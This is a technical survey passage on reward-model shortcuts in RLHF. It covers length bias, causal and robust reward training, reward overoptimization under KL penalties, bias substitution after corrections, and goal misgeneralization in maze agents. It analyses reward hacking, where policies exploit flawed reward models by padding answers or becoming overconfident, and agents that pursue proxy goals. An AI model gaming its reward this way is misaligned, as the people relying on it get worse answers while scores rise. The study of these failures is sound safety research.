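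No term in the loss marks the phrase as spurious, so this robustness must depend on how the architecture and training favor some solutions over others. In ablations, accuracy on the phrase test was 67.3% without the adversary and 46.0% with both information penalties removed. Removing only the penalty on $z^c$ hardly changed the result, at 70.1%, but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on dialogue data from other sources. It is therefore hard to predict which other shortcuts CausalRM would resist.

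They also measured sensitivity to length in mathematics by grouping preferred solutions by length and comparing the groups' average normalized scores. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM. It was 0.12 for ODIN, which has a separate output for length, and 0.09 for a method that penalizes statistical differences between groups of different lengths. Developers have to identify length as a shortcut in advance to use ODIN or the penalty method, but not to use CausalRM.

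### When length carries information

PRISM, a method that Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, developed, requires a list of shortcuts but can handle several at once. A simple rule or a language model measures each one, for example by counting words or rating how much an answer flatters the user. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

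where $K$ is the similarity of the two answers on the listed shortcuts, $r$ is the score and $\Phi_j$ is the measurement of shortcut $j$. The correlation is over a batch of answers.

The first term gives more influence to pairs that don't differ in the shortcuts. If the model currently scores both answers equally and $\lambda_1 = 1$, a pair with identical length and tone ($K = 1$) has a training signal of 0.73, while a pair that differs greatly in both ($K$ near 0) has a signal of 0.5. This makes sense because length can't explain a preference between two answers of the same length. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM consistently improved accuracy on preference data from outside the training distribution.

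The second term is stricter because it penalizes any correlation between scores and length, even if the score depends only on quality and the correlation exists because good answers tend to be longer. Let quality $q$ have variance 1, and let length be $l = q + u$, where $u$ is unrelated variation with variance 1. A perfect reward model has $r = q$, so its scores don't depend on length, but they still have a correlation of 0.71 with it. The most accurate score with no correlation is $q - l/2$, which subtracts points for length. Its mean squared error is 0.5, half the variance of quality. A small $\lambda_2$ would remove only part of the correlation and reduce accuracy less.

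Invariance can therefore mean two things. CROME aims for a score that doesn't change with length when the causal attributes stay the same, and the perfect model meets this condition. For CausalRM, Yang and colleagues state the condition that the reward be independent of the non-causal factors. That condition and PRISM's second term both rule out the perfect model whenever those factors are correlated with quality.

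Even the weaker kind of invariance loses information when the reward model can't judge quality accurately. Suppose the model's reading of an answer's quality has an error with variance $\tau^2$, independent of the variation in length. The lowest possible squared error is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/\tau^2} \quad \text{without length}, \qquad \frac{1}{2 + 1/\tau^2} \quad \text{with length}.$$

Ignoring length raises the error from 0.33 to 0.50 if $\tau^2 = 1$, but only from 0.083 to 0.091 if $\tau^2 = 0.1$. The argument for keeping some weight on length is therefore strongest for weak reward models and for answers that are hard to check, such as a long technical explanation. Length adds little to the accuracy of a model that can verify each step of a proof.

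Length can also be part of what people want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use conciseness as an example, since both extremes are bad and the best level depends on the task. They write the reward as a curve $\beta(z-\gamma)^2$, where $z$ is conciseness and the best level $\gamma$ is higher for a summary than for creative writing. A reward model that ignores conciseness would not capture this preference, and neither would one that subtracts a fixed amount per word. Tone raises a similar problem, because work-related prompts tend to get formal answers and a formal tone may be part of what the user needs.

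However, the error formulas assume that the link between length and quality stays the same as in training. They do not cover a policy that learns to write longer answers because the reward model scores them higher.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Developers who don't want to decide which attributes are spurious can instead choose how large a shift to prepare for. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to minimize

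$$\max_{\mathcal{D}:\ d_{\text{TV}}(\mathcal{D},\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The *total variation distance* $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. The radius $\rho$ limits that share, much as $\gamma$ limits the size of a shift in anchor regression.

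At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons and calculates the loss on each one. It then finds the weights within $\rho$ of equal weights that maximize the weighted average loss, and updates the reward model using the weighted comparisons. In a batch of ten with $\rho = 0.2$, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.1. The algorithm moves all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest loss, raising its weight to 0.3. For linear reward models, Mandal and colleagues prove that this procedure gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case loss in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, if the batches are large enough.

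The extra weight helps if the hardest comparisons are exceptions to a shortcut. Suppose the longer answer wins in 80% of training comparisons. With $\rho = 0.3$, the set of distributions includes one in which longer answers win only half the time, so a model that relies on length will have a high loss there. $\rho$ has to be 0.6 to include a full reversal, in which longer answers win 20% of the time. But the hardest comparisons may also include rater mistakes, and a larger $\rho$ gives those more weight too. At $\rho = 0.9$, the model learns only from the comparison with the highest loss in a batch of ten.

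Reweighting also can't produce comparisons that are missing from the training data. If length and effort always go together in training, they still go together under any weights. The method therefore needs some exceptions in the data, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's positivity assumption also requires.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors over five runs where available.

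| Radius $\rho$ | Gemma-2B, RewardBench | Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback test data | Mistral-7B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 76.2 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 75.4 | 66.4 |

For Gemma-2B, accuracy on RewardBench rose by only 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, as the radius increased to 0.2, and then fell sharply. This pattern would fit moderate protection helping and excessive protection hurting, but the rise is small, and no radius improved on standard training for Mistral-7B. The Gemma-2B average also combines opposite changes. At a radius of 0.2, reasoning accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

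The fall is larger but varies between runs. In one other run, Gemma-2B still scored 73.4% on RewardBench at a radius of 1.0, so a large radius seems to make training unreliable but doesn't ruin every run. The figures for ordinary test data have no error bars and may come from runs that didn't collapse, in which case they understate how much a large radius hurts performance on average.

The guarantee doesn't explain the results on RewardBench. Two collections of text with no comparisons in common have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, so a radius of 0.2 doesn't cover a move from one dataset to another. If the method helps on RewardBench, it is because hard training comparisons have something in common with the new ones. Mandal and colleagues used RewardBench accuracy to identify 0.2 as the best radius, so a developer without such a test would have had no way of choosing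 it.

The same idea gave larger gains in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For Gemma-2B, accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. But accuracy on ordinary test data also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at a radius of 1.0. Protection against shifts shouldn't improve accuracy where there is no shift, so the extra weight on hard examples probably made up for a weakness in standard training.

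### The cost on ordinary test data

Comparing results on ordinary and unfamiliar test data also helps show how much of an improvement comes from removing shortcuts. The table compares each method with a standard reward model built on the same base model. The rows use different tests, so only changes within a row are informative.

| Method | Base model | Training data | Ordinary test data | Unfamiliar test data |
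|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROME, reading both answers together | Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback | 74.55 → 74.02 | 59.97 → 72.71 |
| CausalRM, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems | 67.9 → 70.1 | 83.0 → 85.6 |
| CausalRM, dialogue | Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 70.6 → 72.3 | 59.7 → 62.3 |
| Robust estimation, $\rho = 0.2$ | Gemma-2B | Unified-Feedback | 76.5 → 76.4 | 72.3 → 72.9 |

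CROME's results fit what one would expect from a method that removes shortcuts. Its score fell by half a point on data where the shortcuts still worked and rose by almost 13 points on reWordBench, the unfamiliar data, where they didn't. The loss may be so small because a 9-billion-parameter model can judge quality well enough to make length and formatting mostly redundant. Or CROME may have removed only part of the model's reliance on them.

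CausalRM gained almost as much on ordinary data as on unfamiliar data. With unlimited training data, restricting the information a model can use never makes it more accurate on the distribution it was trained on, so the gains on ordinary data probably came from less overfitting or easier optimization. The same effects may also explain most of the gains on unfamiliar data. In mathematics, the unfamiliar problems were not cases where the standard model's shortcuts failed, since it was much more accurate on them than on the ordinary ones. The averages also hide a drop in accuracy from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, the harder of the two ordinary mathematics sets.

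The phrase test is better evidence that CausalRM resists shortcuts, but Yang and colleagues ran it only with the phrase uninformative, so it doesn't show how much accuracy CausalRM would lose by ignoring the phrase when it helps predict the chosen answer. If they added the phrase to each answer independently, it appeared only in the chosen answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. On such data, a rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time. CausalRM would be right about 71% of the time if it ignored the phrase there too.

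As a rough calculation, suppose the standard model gets 80% of comparisons right when they follow the training pattern and 59.2% when the phrase is uninformative, while CausalRM, which ignores the phrase, gets 70.6% in both cases. CausalRM is then more accurate overall only if the phrase is uninformative in more than about 45% of deployment comparisons. A change in who writes the answers might never push the share that high, but a policy that earned reward for the phrase could soon put it in every answer.

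## How optimizing a reward model creates its own shift

In RLHF, training moves the policy's outputs toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model helps determine how far, and in what direction, its own inputs shift. In a simple case, a short calculation gives both.

### Reweighting the starting model

The policy that exactly maximizes the RLHF objective, the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, is

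$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. After training, the higher-scoring answer is 7.4 times as likely at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 485 million times as likely at $\beta = 0.05$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can produce very different policies.

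Tilting the starting model toward high scores doesn't change the relative proportions of answers to the same prompt that have the same score. So tilting improves average quality if quality keeps rising with the score among the starting model's own answers, even when the reward model relies on a proxy such as length. This argument fails if the proxy meant something different in the preference data, for example if human writers put effort into long answers while the language model pads them. It also fails if quality stops rising at scores that the starting model rarely reaches.

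### How far the features move

Suppose the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, and the reward model is linear with weights $w$. Tilting then produces another normal distribution with the same covariance. Its mean $m$ and its KL divergence from the starting distribution are

$$m = \frac{Sw}{\beta}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{w^\top S w}{2\beta^2}.$$

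Suppose the reward model scores answers only by length, with a weight of 0.3 per standard deviation of the starting model's answer lengths. At $\beta = 0.5$, optimization raises the average length by 0.6 standard deviations, so the average optimized answer is longer than about 73% of the original ones. At $\beta = 0.05$, it raises the average by 6 standard deviations, a length that about one in a billion original answers would reach. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.18 in the first case and 18 in the second.

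Length can increase even when the reward model gives it no weight. Suppose the reward model instead puts the weight of 0.3 on the number of examples in an answer, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length. At $\beta = 0.05$, length still rises by 3 standard deviations. Removing length from the reward model therefore stops length alone from affecting the scores, but the policy's answers can still get longer.

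### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty is what bounds these shifts. With normally distributed features, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from the starting model can't move the average of any standardized feature by more than $\sqrt{2K}$, whatever the reward model. Taking all features together, the possible shifts $m$ are those that satisfy

$$mm^\top \preceq 2K\,S.$$

Anchor regression protects against a set of shifts with the same form. Here $2K$ replaces $\gamma$, and the spread of the starting model's answers replaces the shifts seen between training environments. Developers who control the KL divergence can therefore limit the size of the shift, which a designer preparing for an unknown house style cannot do. But the policy can still move in every direction in which the starting model's answers vary, including along attributes that nobody deliberately varied in the preference data.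 The limit also applies only to the policy's outputs, not to how a deployed system changes the world around it.

The penalty limits the gain as well as the shift. Suppose the true reward for a standardized length $l$ is $0.3\,l - 0.05\,l^2$, so extra length helps up to 3 standard deviations above the average and then starts to hurt. A linear reward model fitted to the starting model's answers gives length a weight of 0.3. It explains about 95% of the variation in true reward among those answers, so its training error is little help in predicting how it will fail once optimization makes answers much longer.

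| $\beta$ | Shift in length | KL divergence | Gain according to reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 18 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 50 | 3.00 | −2.00 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy is safe but gets only about a third of the available gain. As $\beta$ falls to 0.05, the gain drops to zero, although the reward model's scores keep rising. A policy trained on a reward model without length would gain nothing at any $\beta$, so keeping length as a proxy helps when $\beta$ is above 0.05 and hurts when it is below. Raising $\beta$ protects the policy, but it also limits improvement on the features that are rightly rewarded.

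This pattern, called *reward overoptimization*, has been known for years. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) found that true reward fell once KL divergence passed an optimal amount. It studied a fixed reward model, while some newer research looks at what happens when developers try to correct one.

### Low training error and high regret

The $\sqrt{2K}$ limit depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, and the KL penalty is much weaker against rare answers. Suppose the starting model gives a particular bad answer one time in a million. Raising its probability to one in ten requires a KL divergence of only about 1.06. At $\beta = 0.05$, this happens if the reward model scores the bad answer 0.58 points above all the others. An error of that size on one answer in a million adds about 0.0000006 to the average error, far too little for developers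 to notice.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove general results about this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given error $\varepsilon$ and regret $L$, they call a training distribution $D$ *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$. The error is the absolute difference between learned and true reward, divided by the true reward's range. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

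If $D$ gives every combination of situation and action some probability, it is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. A sufficient condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor for future rewards, $R$ is the true reward and $J_R$ is the return it gives a policy. The bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The problem is the minimum, because the required accuracy depends on the rarest combination in the data. With a million equally common combinations and $L = 0.1$, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, and a language model can produce vastly more than a million answers.

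For a fixed $\varepsilon$, $D$ is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and its actions together have probability below $\varepsilon$ in $D$. A reward model could then give those actions a very high reward and be correct everywhere else, with hardly any increase in average error. A policy optimized against that reward model would choose those actions.

Fluri and colleagues describe a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be almost absent from the training data. For an error of $\varepsilon$, every possible training distribution is unsafe if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no actions in common, because no distribution can give them all a probability above $\varepsilon$. With an error of 1%, a hundred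 such policies are enough.

Regularization, such as the KL penalty, restores part of the guarantee. If $D$ covers every combination and the starting policy isn't already the best one under the regularized true reward, a sufficiently accurate reward model is certain to produce a policy with less regret than the starting policy. The new policy may still have high regret, however, and the required accuracy may again be unattainable. For any fixed penalty, $D$ remains unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the actions of a worst possible policy. That probability must be lower than it would without a penalty, because the reward model's error must now be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

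These are all worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough for a distribution to count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues expect reward models based on deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The results do show that a low average error isn't sufficient evidence of safety. The remaining danger depends on how often real reward models overrate rare bad answers, and optimization tends to find the overrated ones.

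### Correcting one bias can shift another

When a policy exploits length, developers can correct the reward model and train again. But correcting one bias can cause harm by moving the policy along another, correlated feature without improving true reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. The basic correction they analyze fits a linear regression of the scores on the features and subtracts the targeted feature's contribution.

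When features are normally distributed, reducing the reward weight on length by $a$ changes the average of another standardized feature by $-\rho a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. Suppose longer answers hedge more, so that length and expressed confidence have a correlation of $-0.5$. At $\beta = 0.05$, reducing the weight on length by 0.3 raises average confidence by 3 standard deviations. Confidence rises even though its own reward weight hasn't changed, because rewarding length had been lowering confidence. If length also has a correlation of 0.2 with factual accuracy, average accuracy falls by 1.2 standard deviations.

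Lamparth and colleagues compare the policies that result from the original and corrected reward models. They classify the outcome by the change in true reward and by whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one has changed. A feature counts as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other features.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature moves |
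|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large, in which case a smaller one would help, or because the targeted feature carries real information about quality, in which case even a partial correction does harm. Developers can tell these apart by applying different fractions of the correction and measuring the true reward each time. A correction's outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate it, for example on whether humans or AI judges supplied the ratings. This is a separate category called *audit-distribution sensitivity*.

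Any movement in another spurious feature counts as substitution, even if the policy now exploits that feature less than before. But a feature like length that is partly informative usually doesn't count as spurious, so the classification ignores movement toward it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they can therefore miss cases of substitution.

### What a fixed test set can't determine

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit distribution, such as a benchmark of answer pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed audit distribution can reliably distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the score uses the true reward of every answer.

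The proof uses three features that are independent in the audit data. The reward model adds up all three, but the true reward depends only on the third, and the correction removes the first. The starting model's answers also vary in all three features, but the correlations between the features differ from those in the audit data. The table gives the results at $\beta = 1$, with one correlation that the proof leaves open set to 0.25.

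| Outcome | Correlation of features 1 and 2 | Correlation of features 1 and 3 | Change in feature 2 | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Only the starting model differs between the rows. The audit data, both versions of the reward model and the true reward are the same, so every audit score is the same. In the substitution row, the second feature falls, which wouldn't normally be called substitution. With a correlation of $-0.5$, the second feature would rise by the same amount, and the audit scores would still not change.

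Audit scores can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against them. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results when the policy chose the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it was trained with reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different regret.

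There is also an exception when the audit data come from the starting model. Developers who know $\beta$ can then weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate how the optimized policy would behave without training it. In the normal example, this works well for small shifts. After a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, a thousand reweighted answers are about as informative as 700 from the optimized policy. After a shift of 3, it takes about 8,100 reweighted answers to match one from the optimized policy.

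### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens it contained, with four training runs per setting. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that each of its answers was correct.

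| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The larger penalty shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but the model became more confident and gave more wrong answers on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also predicted correctness less well. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

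Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution. It may happen because reward models tend to favor confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. They did not test this explanation directly, and the 15-point fall in accuracy is much larger than the 4-point rise in confidence. Some of the damage may therefore be overcorrection that has little to do with confidence. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

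Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The penalty of 8 removed 34 tokens, far more than needed to undo that increase, and left answers shorter than before training. The penalty of 4 returned length to roughly its original level, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a heavy penalty than against a moderate one.

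### Thirty published corrections

A correction can also fail because its developers measured the bias differently from how the policy encounters it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to scores by answer length and subtracts it from them. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. This figure pools answers to different prompts, but a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. For answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

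The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. After the correction, the choices were significantly worse for two of the five models, better for two and about the same for one, though all the differences were small. Fein and colleagues' linear-probe method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the choices for four of the five models and worsened them for one.

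Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish that its correction had succeeded. For five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy's answers were.

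Missing evidence doesn't mean that a method failed. CROME, the method that trains reward models on answers rewritten one attribute at a time, is among the twelve. A policy trained with it had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for one trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its developers also tracked length and refusals of harmless requests, and refusals rose by at most 0.7 points. These results are fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but they don't show whether the policy became more confident or more sycophantic.

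### Testing on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a correction on the policy-induced distribution. Developers optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare the two policies' answers. They should measure true reward and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The researchers recommend at least two starting models from different families, because a correction can work with one model and fail with another. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because halving the spread has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ but leaves ranking accuracy unchanged.

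They prove that this evidence is enough to classify the outcome. The proof is short because the categories are defined by exactly these changes in true reward and in the features. Obtaining the measurements is harder. If developers could easily measure true reward, they would have less need for a reward model. In practice they use a substitute such as a benchmark or an AI judge, and a judge with the same preferences as the reward model would miss the same errors. In the length-penalty experiment, developers who had checked only MMLU would have found nothing wrong.

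Testing three features can show that the policy didn't shift toward any of them, but it may have shifted toward another feature that nobody measured. Comparing averages can also miss a change in spread, such as when a policy becomes overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others.

The test also has to involve as much optimization as the eventual training. Choosing the best of 64 answers imitates an optimized policy with little compute, but if scores are normally distributed, it raises the average score by only about 2.3 standard deviations, whereas training at $\beta = 0.05$ in the length example moves the policy by 6. A correction could therefore pass the best-of-64 test and still fail after full training.

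### Refitting the reward model during training

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares updating the reward model with removing the unstable feature. Its reward model learns to distinguish example answers from the policy's own using eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The policy earns reward for answers that resemble the examples.

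The reward model had already learned to favor longer answers before the policy's training began. When the researchers kept the reward model fixed during training, the policy's average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. By the end, the reward model almost always rated the policy's answers as more like the examples than the examples themselves. This happened despite a KL penalty. When the researchers regularly refitted the reward model to the policy's latest answers, average length stayed near 648 tokens.

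The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy to the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties. Some policies first received supervised fine-tuning on the example answers, which alone gave a win rate of 79.0%.

| Starting point | Length in reward model | Fixed reward model | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After fine-tuning | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
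| Without fine-tuning | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without fine-tuning | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

With a fixed reward model, removing length was much better from both starting points. With refitting after fine-tuning, keeping length was slightly better than removing it, but the difference was within the margin of error. With refitting but no fine-tuning, removing length was still better by 12.5 points. Wiliński and colleagues used a single AI judge, and their margins of error don't include variation between training runs. Refitting was also relatively easy because they could reuse the same example answers. A reward model that learns from human preferences would need new ratings each time the policy moved beyond the answers that people had already compared.

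## Proxy goals in reinforcement learning agents

The failures in the previous section began with a reward model that scored some answers wrongly. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. The risk depends on how often training includes situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and on whether training optimizes average or worst-case performance.

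### Levels where two goals come apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an agent that faces many *levels*, such as mazes with different layouts. In its main example, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal for "go to the cheese".

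A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. This is true when the cheese is in the corner or when the only route to the corner passes through the cheese. A level is a *distinguishing situation* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

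Distinguishing levels, where the cheese is outside the corner, make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The most worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one, so the cheese is almost always in the corner during training but rarely there in deployment.

### What each objective permits

Ordinary training optimizes expected return over the training levels but rarely reaches the exact maximum. Suppose it ends with a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal throughout deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

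The proof constructs a policy that loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment levels and the mouse never reaches it there, its average deployment loss is about 0.9.

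Raising $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ reduces the possible loss in deployment only gradually. If levels of each type are alike in training and deployment, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in training can lose up to $\beta\varepsilon/\alpha$ in deployment. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta = 90\%$, the possible loss is 0.45 when $\alpha = 2\%$ and 0.09 when $\alpha = 10\%$.

*Minimax expected regret* replaces the fixed training distribution with an adversary that picks the levels where the policy has the highest regret. If $\theta$ is a level, $\Lambda$ a distribution over levels and $V$ the expected return under the intended goal, training solves

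$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big], \qquad G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. A policy that observes the whole level can be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. The trained policy's expected regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution the adversary could have picked, including the deployment distribution. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it, so the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is.

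The adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing return because an adversary that minimized return could wall off the cheese. Every policy would then fail, and the mouse would learn nothing. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), regret is low on trivial and unsolvable levels, and highest on levels that are hard but solvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case return can still produce goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy.

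### What robustness costs

Maximizing expected return allows a proxy goal, much as the naive fit allowed length to stand in for effort. This does little harm if distinguishing levels stay rare in deployment, so $\beta$ corresponds to the size of the shift. Minimizing worst-case regret corresponds to full invariance, because the policy has to work for every mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that only a policy that minimizes worst-case regret can be robust to every possible shift.

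In the length example, full invariance reduced accuracy, but here the minimum regret is zero, so a robust policy loses no return even in training. The cases differ because the reward model couldn't observe writers' effort, which made length a useful clue, while the mouse can see the cheese and doesn't need the corner as a clue.

The tradeoff reappears if the cheese is hidden. Suppose the mouse has to choose which of two places to search first, and gets a return of 1 if it chooses correctly and 0.5 if it has to go on to the other place. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels, searching there first gives an average return of 0.995. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses each place with equal probability, which gives a regret of 0.25 in every level and an average return of 0.75. In deployment, searching the corner first gives a higher average return as long as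 the cheese is there more than half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem also covers partially observed levels, but its guarantee is then weaker by the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three mazes. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and measured the average return on 256 distinguishing levels. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behavior.

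| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and pursued the proxy goal competently on distinguishing ones. Training for much longer made the agent slightly more robust in the dish environment, as expected if longer training lowers $\varepsilon$.

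The researchers used two methods that approximate minimax regret. *Robust prioritized level replay* samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. Both methods usually gave distinguishing levels a much larger share of training than $\alpha$. In the corner maze, every version prevented misgeneralization at $\alpha = 1\%$, where ordinary training failed to prevent it.

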